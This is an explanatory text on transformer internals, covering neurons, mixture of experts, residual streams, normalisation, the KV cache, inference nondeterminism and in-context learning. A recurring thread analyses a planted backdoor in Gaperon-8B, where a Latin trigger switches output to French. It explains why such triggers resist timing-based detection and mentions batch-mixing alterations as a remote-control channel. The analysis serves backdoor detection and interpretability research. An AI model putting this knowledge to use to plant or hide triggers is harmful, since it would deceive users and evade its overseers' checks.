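Gerstner and Schütze also examined individual neurons in OLMo-7B, an open research model. One neuron promotes the word "well" when both of its readings indicate that "well" is a likely continuation, and it fired most strongly after "Oh". They call this double checking. A single test accepts every vector on one side of a boundary, which is half of all directions. Two perpendicular tests that must both be positive accept only a quarter, so the neuron can pick out a concept more precisely. Another neuron promotes "these" when words like "today" and "nowadays" are likely but "these" isn't yet, presumably because of the phrase "these days".

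SiLU's small negative values also matter in practice. A neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer mostly lowers the score of "again". After "once", however, its gate was slightly negative, which reversed the sign of the product, so the neuron raised the score instead. Earlier researchers had often treated SiLU as a smooth version of ReLU, an approximation that would have missed this effect. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so these examples show what gated neurons can do but not how common such tidy conditions are.

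### Reading the layer as a memory

The sum over neurons resembles attention. Each neuron has a key, which the input matches to some degree, and a value, which the layer adds in proportion to the match. Unlike in attention, these keys and values are weights, the same for every text, and the matches don't have to sum to one. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out the resemblance. It was still unknown what a trained model stores in these keys and values.

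In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all, and ran every sentence of the training text through the model to find the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then searched each neuron's set for patterns that occurred at least three times. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average.

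In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, patterns based on topic or meaning were more common, such as text about television shows or an unfinished time range like "from 7:00 pm Friday until".

To interpret each neuron's output vector, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that produces the logits and took the highest-scoring token. They compared this token with the one that followed in the text that activated the neuron most. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In layers 1 to 10, they almost never matched. So some neurons in the upper layers store something like "after this pattern, predict this word", but this test showed no such link for most neurons.

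The layer's output also rarely depends on a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, which is at least several hundred. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top-ranked token matched the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

The experiment shows that many entries contribute to each prediction, and that their combination usually differs from every individual entry. Comparing the layer to a memory therefore describes its arithmetic well but is less reliable as a guide to its content. The capital of Peru, for example, may not have its own entry that someone could look up or delete.

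### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons averaged 3.6 patterns each, which suggests that they don't each have a single meaning. For example, one neuron in the fifth layer of Geva and colleagues' model responded most strongly to texts that mostly ended in "press", which referred to journalists in some texts and to pushing a button in others. Two other texts ended in "switched".

A later test with a stricter question had much less encouraging results. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. One researcher looked at the ten texts that most activated each neuron, without knowing which method had produced them, and judged whether they shared a clear pattern. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 neurons. Six neurons responded to something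 superficial, such as a particular word, and eight to a concept.

The two results are compatible. Geva and colleagues accepted any pattern that three of 25 texts shared, so a neuron that mixes five unrelated topics can show several such patterns and still fail the stricter test. But the studies also used different models, and one of them had a small sample of 50 neurons, judged by one annotator.

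The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. As Gerstner and Schütze recount, Elhage and others argued in 2022 that a model represents more features than its vectors have entries by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, a vector of two numbers can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron with weights (1, 0) receives 1 when only the first feature is present, and −0.5 when only one of the others is. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the neuron responds correctly as long as only one feature appears at a time. If the first and second appear together, they interfere, and the neuron receives only 0.5.

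If features are directions that involve many neurons, inspecting neurons one by one is the wrong method. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Ye and colleagues included these features in the same blind test, and 35 of 50 had no clear pattern, hardly better than the earlier 36. In an automated test, a language model described what activates a feature, then used the description to predict where it would activate. The autoencoder's features scored 0.78 and the neurons 0.71. But an untrained layer with random weights scored 0.68, so a high score is weak evidence that anyone has understood the model.

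A neuron with a clear meaning may therefore take part in behaviours that an inspector wouldn't see from its top examples, and a single behaviour may be spread over many neurons, none of which looks unusual.

### Mixture of experts: choosing which weights to use

Many large models replace the single feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The choice falls to a router, which is usually one more fixed matrix. The router multiplies the vector at a position by this matrix to get one score per expert. The layer then runs the experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by shares $p_e$ that it computes from the scores:

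$$y=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}}p_e\,\text{FFN}_e(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.9 and −1.0, and it runs the two with the highest scores, the first and the third. If it applies softmax to those two scores, their shares are 0.55 and 0.45. At the next position the vector is different, so the scores are too, and the layer may choose another pair.

Training sets the router's weights along with all the others, and the resulting division of work among the experts need not match any category that a person would recognise. Despite the name "expert", nothing in the design requires one expert for medicine and another for law.

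This arrangement lets a model have many weights without using all of them for every token. Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion weights per token, or about 6%, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The company's smaller *Mistral Small 4* has 128 experts and uses four for each token.

Routing is a more abrupt if-then than a neuron's threshold. A neuron just above its threshold adds very little, but a small change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another that contains millions of different weights. Routing also makes testing harder, because a test gives no information about an expert's weights if the router never chooses that expert.

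### Ordinary conditions and planted ones

The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has 32 feed-forward layers with 14,336 neurons each, so it evaluates 458,752 small conditions for every token. It uses them to tell a river bank from a savings bank, close a bracket that is still open, and continue a French text in French. A search for conditional behaviour in its weights would therefore flag the entire model.

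A planted condition uses the same mechanism. Kulumba and colleagues ran Gaperon-8B on a damaged version of its Latin trigger, which left the model writing in English. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with that component's output from a run with the trigger intact. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward layer alone restored about 63% of the shift towards French, and the next largest effect was about a third of that size. This layer turns a signal that the trigger was present into higher logits for French words. Kulumba and colleagues also concluded that the layer handles this signal in the same way as the one from ordinary French text, which makes the trigger hard to remove without damaging the model's French.

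An if-then in the weights is not by itself evidence of tampering, since either training or an attacker editing the neurons directly could have produced it. Suspicion has to be based on the particular condition and its effect, such as a rare phrase that changes the output in a way the phrase's meaning doesn't explain.

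## Residual connections, normalisation and one complete pass

The attention heads that pick up Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger are in layers 3 to 7, counting from 0. The feed-forward layer that turns the signal into French is in layer 31, the last one. The signal can cross the layers in between because each part of a transformer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it.

### The residual stream

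Call each attention part and each feed-forward layer a sublayer, and write $x_l$ for the running vectors that enter layer $l$, one row per position. The layer then makes two updates:

$$h_l=x_l+\text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(x_l))$$

$$x_{l+1}=h_l+\text{FFN}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

Norm is a rescaling step, explained below. Chen's Tsinghua University lecture slides, *典型大语言模型架构*, reproduce the code for Llama, which looks much the same. The code saves a copy of the vectors, normalises them, runs attention and adds the copy back, then does the same for the feed-forward layer. Engineers call this addition a residual connection, because the sublayer only has to compute the difference between what came in and what should go out.

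Putting the updates for all 32 layers together gives

$$x_{32}=x_0+\sum_{l=0}^{31}(a_l+f_l)$$

where $x_0$ comes from the embedding table, $a_l$ is the output of the attention part in layer $l$ and $f_l$ is the output of its feed-forward layer. The final vector is therefore a sum of 65 terms. As *ARLoop* (2026) points out, each term enters every later sum with a fixed coefficient of one.

Suppose the running vector has three numbers and a head in layer 5 adds (0, 0, 2) to it. If the sublayers after it write only to the first two numbers, the 2 is still there in layer 31, and a neuron with weights (0, 0, 1) can respond to it. The sublayers in between don't have to do anything to preserve the 2. It disappears only if a later sublayer adds something like (0, 0, −2).

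Without the addition, every sublayer would have to pass the signal on. Fifty-two sublayers separate the attention part of layer 5 from the feed-forward layer of layer 31. If each reproduced 90% of the signal it received, about 0.4% of the original would arrive.

Kulumba and colleagues observed this kind of persistence in Gaperon-8B. None of the feed-forward layers from 5 to 30 helped carry the trigger signal. But corrupting the running vector at the last position, at any layer, stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been in the vector at every layer. One attention part, in layer 17, had a noticeable effect, but they could not establish what it does.

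The addition also helps training. If $x$ changes slightly, $x+f(x)$ changes by the same amount plus the change in $f(x)$. Information about how to reduce the error can therefore reach the early layers directly, even when $f$ passes on very little of it.

### Normalisation

A sum of 65 terms can become large, and a sublayer works badly if its input is ten times bigger for one text than for another. So the model rescales the vector before each sublayer. The original transformer used layer normalisation:

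$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i$$

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries and σ² is their variance. The gains $\gamma_i$ and shifts $\beta_i$ are weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the shifts and divides by the root mean square of the $d$ entries:

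$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

For the vector (3, 4), the mean of the squares is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and its square root is about 3.54. With gains of 1 and ignoring ε, RMSNorm divides the vector by this root, which gives (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result because its entries are in the same proportion. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 3.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, which gives (−1, 1). According to *Representative LLM Architectures*, an online guide, RMSNorm takes less computation and often makes a negligible difference to the quality of the finished model.

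The gains are a tiny part of the model, but they can ruin a training run. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the gains got stuck at their starting value of 1 when all weights were stored in a compact 16-bit format. The nearest numbers that format can represent are 0.996 and 1.0078, so small enough adjustments round back to 1. Training became unstable, and some runs failed. The fix was to store each gain divided by a constant such as 20, then multiply by that constant during the forward pass. This works because the format has much finer steps near 0.05 than near 1.

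Rescaling also makes each sublayer's effect depend on what the others write. Suppose one sublayer has written (3, 0) and another (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), is normalised to (0.85, 1.13), so the first sublayer's 3 reaches the next sublayer as 0.85. If the other sublayer had written (0, 40), the root mean square would be 28.4, and the same 3 would arrive as 0.11, about an eighth as large.

Normalisation is not additive, and neither are the shares in attention or the thresholds in feed-forward layers. Normalising (3, 0) and (0, 4) separately gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), but normalising their sum, (3, 4), gives (0.85, 1.13). This makes it harder to measure what a single component contributes. The components' outputs add up exactly in the running vector, but normalisation then scales them by an amount that depends on the size of the total.

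### Before or after the sublayer

Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the addition:

$$x'=\text{Norm}(x+f(x))$$

This arrangement, post-norm, rescales the running vector, including everything earlier sublayers wrote. Suppose each sublayer's output is half the size of the running vector and unrelated to it in direction. The addition lengthens the vector by about 12%, and normalisation shrinks it back. A signal from layer 5 would shrink to about a three-hundredth of its original size 52 sublayers later. Training can counteract this to some extent, and the 2017 model worked. But post-norm models were hard to train and needed a careful warm-up, in which weight adjustments start very small and gradually grow.

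The two update equations above use pre-norm, which several groups proposed in 2018. It normalises only the copy that goes into the sublayer, so the running vector keeps its full contents. Pre-norm models could train without a warm-up and learned faster, but many developers still use a warm-up. The smallest Gaperon model, for example, used one that lasted 2,000 steps.

Pre-norm has a milder problem. The running vector tends to grow with depth, so each sublayer's share of it shrinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that the developers of the Kimi models call this dilution. If all 65 terms had the same size and unrelated directions, their total would be about eight times as large as one term, since √65 ≈ 8. After the last normalisation, each term would be about an eighth of the size it would have alone, a far smaller loss than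 a reduction to a three-hundredth.

Some models put the normalisation elsewhere. *Representative LLM Architectures* describes how OLMo 2 normalises each sublayer's output just before adding it to the running vector, while Gemma 3 normalises both the sublayer's input and its output. Neither model rescales the running vector itself. Gaperon's developers chose the OLMo 2 design for their largest model, which has 24 billion weights, to reduce the risk of a failed training run.

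### Newer connections between layers

For years, developers changed the plain addition less than any other part of the transformer. Several large models released in 2026 use one of two replacements for it.

Hyper-connections keep several running vectors, or streams, at each position instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, gives the update as

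$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

The rows of $X_l$ are the streams. $A_l$ combines them into one input of ordinary width for the sublayer $F_l$, and $C_l$ distributes the sublayer's output over the streams. $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares this to a memory spanning the layers, where $C_l$ determines where a layer's output is stored and $A_l$ determines what the next layer retrieves.

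The first version had a serious flaw. According to *mHC* (2025), free mixing destroys the property that made residual connections useful, namely that a signal passes through unchanged unless something acts on it, and large models became unstable in training. DeepSeek's remedy requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. With two streams, for example, $B_l$ could be

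$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

If a signal has strength 5 in one stream and 1 in the other, mixing changes these to 4.6 and 1.4. The total is still 6, so mixing can spread a signal between streams but can't amplify it or make it vanish. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash also uses this design, with four streams.

Attention residuals tackle dilution directly. They replace the equal-weight sum with a weighted one:

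$$x_l=\sum_{i<l}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the output of an earlier sublayer, or the token's embedding. The shares $\alpha_{l,i}$ sum to one, and the model computes them much as an attention head does, but across layers at one position instead of across positions in one layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on one model with this design, explains that the query is a trained constant and the keys come from the earlier outputs, so the shares differ from token to token. To save memory, that model adds outputs as usual within blocks of four layers and uses weighted sums only between blocks.

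Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, also uses attention residuals. Kimi (2026) says they selectively retrieve information across layers. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka) reports that they add about 4% overhead in training and 2% in use, and bring a small but consistent improvement.

Both designs make the path between layers depend on the input. In DeepSeek-V4, the model computes part of $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ from the current vectors. In Kimi K3, a later layer may give an early signal a large coefficient for one token and a coefficient near zero for the next, whereas in Gaperon-8B that coefficient is always one. An inspector would need new tools for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most existing methods for interpreting transformers assume a single residual stream and don't carry over directly to models with several streams.

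### One input from start to finish

Gaperon-8B uses plain addition and pre-norm, so its forward pass is easier to follow. The example text is "The capital of Peru is", which we assume the tokenizer splits into five tokens. The dimensions below come from *Gaperon*. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the same feed-forward sizes for Llama 3, whose architecture Gaperon-8B follows.

| Step | Shape of the data |
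|---|---|
| Token numbers | 5 whole numbers |
| Vectors from the embedding table | 5 × 4,096 |
| Normalised copy for attention | 5 × 4,096 |
| Queries, for 32 heads | 32 grids of 5 × 128 |
| Keys and values, shared by groups of four heads | 8 grids of 5 × 128 for each |
| Attention scores and shares | 32 grids of 5 × 5 |
| Head outputs, joined and projected, then added | 5 × 4,096 |
| Normalised copy for the feed-forward layer | 5 × 4,096 |
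| Gate and up values | 5 × 14,336 for each |
| Output of the down matrix, then added | 5 × 4,096 |
| Running vectors after all 32 layers | 5 × 4,096 |
| Last position, after a final normalisation | 4,096 |
| Logits | 128,256 |
| Probabilities | 128,256 |

The eight steps from the first normalised copy to the second addition make up one layer. The model carries them out 32 times, with different weights each time. The running vectors have the same shape at the end of a layer as at the start, which makes the additions possible.

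The step from the last vector to the logits is the unembedding. Its matrix has one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the final running vector was (3, 4) and the vocabulary consisted of three city names:

| Token | Row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | (2, 1) | 2·0.85 + 1·1.13 = 2.83 | 66% |
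| Cusco | (1, 1) | 1·0.85 + 1·1.13 = 1.98 | 28% |
| Paris | (−1, 1) | −1·0.85 + 1·1.13 = 0.28 | 5% |

Softmax gives the probabilities in the last column. If a sublayer had added more to the first number, the model would have favoured "Lima" over "Paris". Any part of the model, including one that responds to a trigger, ultimately affects the text in this way.

In training, the model computes logits at all five positions, because each has a next token to predict. To continue the text, it needs only the logits at the last position, which is also the only position that can draw on the whole input.

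### Where the eight billion weights are

*Representative LLM Architectures* reproduces the configuration file of Llama 3.1 8B, which gives every number needed to count the weights. In each layer, the query and output matrices have 4,096 × 4,096 weights each. The key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024 each, because there are eight sets of keys and values instead of 32. Attention therefore has 41,943,040 weights per layer. The three feed-forward matrices have 4,096 × 14,336 each, or 176,160,768 together.

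| Component | Calculation | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 | 6.5% |
| Attention | 32 × 41,943,040 | 1,342,177,280 | 16.7% |
| Feed-forward layers | 32 × 176,160,768 | 5,637,144,576 | 70.2% |
| Normalisation gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| Unembedding matrix | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 | 6.5% |
| **Total** | | **8,030,261,248** | |

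There are 65 sets of gains because each layer has two and the final normalisation has one. The configuration file specifies that the embedding table and the unembedding matrix are separate. Some models use one matrix for both, which would save half a billion weights here.

### Operations per token

Each weight in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The matrices inside the layers contain 6.98 billion weights, so they account for about 14 billion operations, and the unembedding adds another billion. The embedding table adds almost no computation, since the model only looks up a row.

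Attention also compares queries with keys and blends values, and this work grows with the length of the text. Each earlier token adds 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 2 steps × 2 operations, or 524,288 operations. With five tokens that is negligible. With 8,192 tokens it comes to 4.3 billion, and Chen calculates a total of about 19.3 billion operations per token. At around 28,600 tokens, comparing and blending would take as much work as all the matrices together.

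Nineteen billion operations is a small amount of work for a modern chip. Chen estimates that an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could process about 4,280 input tokens per second at half its peak speed.

### What stays the same for every input

Llama 3 and Gaperon-8B are dense models, so they use all their layers and matrices for every token. For an input of a given length, the order and number of operations are the same whatever the text is. Five tokens about Peru and five tokens of gibberish go through the same 32 layers and the same multiplications. Within a forward pass, a dense transformer can't skip a block of code when a condition fails or repeat a step until it gets a result, as an ordinary program can. Even when a neuron's gate is almost closed, the computer still multiplies the neuron's output by the down matrix and adds the tiny result.

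Some details can vary without changing this. The chip may add up the terms of a dot product in a different order when it processes several users' requests together, which can change the last digits of the result. *DeepSeek-V4* describes routines that prevent such differences. A mixture-of-experts model also uses different weights for different tokens, though usually the same number of them. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

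So a planted condition in a dense model doesn't need an extra step that runs only when the trigger appears. Gaperon-8B does the same amount of arithmetic whether its last nine tokens are the Latin trigger or any other nine tokens. Someone who timed a single pass or counted its operations couldn't tell the two apart, because only the activation values differ.

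## Generating text: what changes while the weights stay constant

One forward pass produces probabilities for only the next token. To write a sentence, the software runs the model many times, each time with the same weights and a slightly longer text.

### The loop

Given the text "The capital of Peru is", Gaperon-8B computes a probability for each of its 128,256 tokens. A short piece of ordinary code called the sampler picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then runs on the longer text, and the loop repeats until the sampler picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Some models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same loop produces this text, which adds to what the model can compute.

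In the example with three city names, the probabilities were 66% for "Lima", 28% for "Cusco" and 5% for "Paris". The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "Lima" if the number is below 0.66, "Cusco" if it is between 0.66 and 0.95, and "Paris" if it is higher. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws.

Most samplers also have a setting called temperature, which divides all the logits before softmax. The logits in the example were 2.83, 1.98 and 0.28:

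| Temperature | Lima | Cusco | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 66% | 28% | 5% |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 14% |

At temperature 0 the sampler skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

### The KV cache

A naive generation loop reprocesses the whole text for each new token, so it repeats nearly all of its work. After the model adds "Lima" to the five tokens about Peru, a full pass would process all six positions, although the first five haven't changed.

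The causal mask makes this unnecessary. The vector for "Peru" enters the first layer with no information about other positions. The attention part of that layer adds information only from tokens up to and including "Peru", and the feed-forward part processes the vector on its own. The vector entering the second layer therefore depends only on "The capital of Peru". The same reasoning applies to each of the remaining 31 layers, so later tokens cannot change any number at that position.

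The new position still needs the keys and values of the earlier ones, so the software stores them in a KV cache. It can discard the old queries, because each query is used only at its own position. In the encoder of the original transformer, which had no causal mask, a new word would have changed every other vector and made such a cache useless.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases that result. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, each pass processes only the newest token and adds its keys and values to the cache. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,999 positions. Without a cache, it would process about 1.5 million.

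The cost is memory. For each token, Gaperon-8B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for eight heads in 32 layers:

$$2\times 128\times 8\times 32=65{,}536\ \text{numbers}$$

At two bytes each, that is 131,072 bytes per token, or about 537 megabytes for the model's full context of 4,096 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the size of this cache as one reason for using only eight sets of keys and values. With 32 sets, the same context would take 2.1 gigabytes. Even with eight sets, a model of this shape would need 17.2 gigabytes for a context of 131,072 tokens, which is more than its weights take up.

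Linear-attention layers avoid this growth. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) reports that each such layer in the Qwen3.5 models keeps a fixed-size matrix and a short window of recent inputs, however long the text becomes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), only a quarter of the layers in these models have a KV cache, so the models need about a quarter of the cache memory they would need if every layer had one.

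The contents of the cache follow entirely from the weights and the tokens, so even a half-gigabyte cache doesn't let the model store information from any other source. Anyone who has the weights and the tokens can delete the cache and recompute it with only small rounding differences.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Two runs of the same checkpoint can differ for several reasons. The context may differ without the user noticing, because the software around a chatbot often adds instructions, the date or retrieved documents to what the user typed. The sampler may start from a different seed. Even with the same context and greedy decoding, the order of additions can differ, often because of the other requests the server is processing at the same time.

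The order matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010:

$$(1000+4)+4=1000\qquad 1000+(4+4)=1010$$

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

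When Gaperon-8B multiplies a vector by one of its weight matrices, each number in the result is a sum of at least 4,096 terms, which can be added in many orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that it is mostly wrong to attribute varying answers to the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many cores finish. In its test, a graphics chip multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times and produced identical results every time. But the result for one row changed when the chip processed that row alone instead of together with 2,047 others.

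To run efficiently, servers combine requests from several users into a batch, and the routines that multiply matrices divide up the sums differently for small and large batches. A server would therefore give the same results if it received exactly the same batches again. But a user can't see or control the batch, so from the user's side the answer varies with how busy the server is.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.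 In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the fastest repeatable version.

A tiny difference in a logit usually has no effect because the same token still ranks first, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once the two runs choose different tokens, their contexts differ and their texts diverge. Gond and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 350 requests, first one at a time and then in varying batches. The outputs typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

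Long chains of thought contain more near-ties, so small errors can change the final answer. Yuan and colleagues tested models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics chips and in batch size. In BF16, a reasoning model with seven billion weights had a standard deviation in accuracy of about nine percentage points across the set-ups on a set of competition maths problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of thought, it was about two points. In FP32, each model's accuracy was the same in all 12 set-ups.

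Popular serving programs now offer repeatable modes, but these don't always give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked whether logits were identical to the last bit, and also compared logits computed with a KV cache against logits computed afresh from the same tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the serving program vLLM matched in only 53 of 384 such comparisons in its default mode, but in all of them in its repeatable mode. On Gemma3-4B, the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, both produced mismatches in every kind of test. So the digits a computer produces can depend on the cache, even though the cache leaves the mathematical result unchanged. The researchers' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it was slower than the default modes of both programs.

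Speed is probably the main reason providers don't make every answer repeatable. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and the rate fell to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests needed no such correction. Results can still differ between types of chip, which *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses by making the order of addition depend only on the dimensions of the matrices.

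In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. Other requests can then influence a token more directly, because it may have to use another expert if their tokens have filled its first choice. *DiFR* (2025) lists this as a further source of variation. An attacker can also alter a model to mix the requests in a batch, which is a possible channel for remote control.

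Two different answers to the same question are weak evidence of a hidden condition, because temperature or rounding explains most such cases. Rounding mainly matters when the top tokens have nearly equal scores. A planted behaviour that puts its preferred tokens far ahead should therefore appear in every greedy run with the trigger, while one that puts them slightly ahead might appear in only some runs.

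### What remains after a conversation

When a user sends a second message, the software gives the model the whole conversation again, or the part that still fits in the context. The model can use the first message only because that message is part of the new input.

After the conversation, the server may keep the KV cache for a while in case another request starts with the same text. Qin and colleagues' system reuses a stored section only after checking that the new request has exactly the same tokens through the end of that section. Recomputing the keys and values would give the same result, so reuse carries nothing from one conversation to the next beyond the text they share.

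Some chatbots recall a user's name or job weeks later without any change to their weights. Ordinary software saves notes in a database and inserts them into the context of later conversations. An agent that writes a file and reads it later uses the same method. In both cases, the memory is stored outside the weights, where an operator can read or delete it.

This rules out some imagined backdoors. A model with fixed weights has no counter that goes up with each conversation, so it can't start to misbehave after its thousandth user unless its context includes the count or a proxy for it, such as the date. It can count messages within a single conversation because the earlier ones are in its context.

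### Learning from the context

Given "tall: short, hot: cold, wet:", a language model will probably continue with "dry" without being told to give opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. They first noticed the ability in GPT-3. Induction heads, which continue patterns in the context, are one mechanism behind it.

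It is tempting to say that the examples reprogram the model. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give this idea an exact form. Suppose a feed-forward layer starts by multiplying its input by a fixed matrix W. Without the examples, the input at the last position would be a vector $a$. With them, attention adds information, and the input becomes $a+\Delta a$. Is there a changed matrix, $W+\Delta W$, that would give the same result without the examples? It would have to satisfy

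$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=W(a+\Delta a)$$

Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\,a=W\Delta a$. Many matrices satisfy this. To find the smallest one, try a matrix of the form $u\,a^{\top}$, in which every row is a multiple of $a$. Multiplying it by $a$ gives $u\,(a^{\top}a)=u\,\|a\|^2$, where $\|a\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $a$. This equals $W\Delta a$ if $u=W\Delta a/\|a\|^2$. So, as long as $a$ isn't zero,

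$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

For a check with small numbers, take the matrix from the very first example, with $a=(1,2)$ and $\Delta a=(0,5)$. Then $W\Delta a=(5,15)$ and $\|a\|^2=5$, which gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix}\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\2&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The changed matrix turns (1, 2) into (9, 20), the same output that the original matrix gives for (1, 7), the input with the examples.

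The identity is exact, but the computer never calculates $\Delta W$, as Dherin and colleagues stress. They prove only that a different computation, using $\Delta W$, would have the same output. The matrix also depends on $a$, and so on the token at that position. Suppose another token has the vector (2, 1) and the examples add the same (0, 5) to it. The correct change in the result is again (5, 15), but the $\Delta W$ above adds (4, 12). For a token with the vector (2, −1), it adds nothing. Each new token therefore needs a new matrix, whereas a real change to the weights would be the same for all tokens.

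The derivation also holds for random weights and for a prompt with no examples, so it can't by itself explain why trained models learn well from context. Dherin and colleagues looked for an explanation in experiments. In a ten-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships between numbers, they confirmed the identity to about one part in a million, using an extra vector to account for the residual connections. They also found that the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from training on the same examples. When they combined the changes for up to 100 different inputs into one fixed matrix, it approximated the effect of the examples on new inputs too. These results are suggestive, but they come from small models doing regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to other positions and layers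 and leaves models trained on language for later work.

So a text can have the same effect as a temporary edit of the weights, whether helpful or harmful. We can also describe the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B this way. But the stored weights don't change, and the effect ends when the text leaves the context.

### Where "constant weights" has exceptions

Some systems do change numbers that deserve the name of weights, at very different times:

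| What changes | When | How long the change lasts | In public use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory matrix of a linear-attention layer | At every token | Until the request ends | Yes |
| Part of the weights, by training on the prompt | While the model processes the prompt | Until the software resets them | Apparently only in research |
| A small add-on file of weights | Between requests | Until the software swaps it | Yes |
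| The whole checkpoint | When the provider updates the product | Until the next update | Yes |

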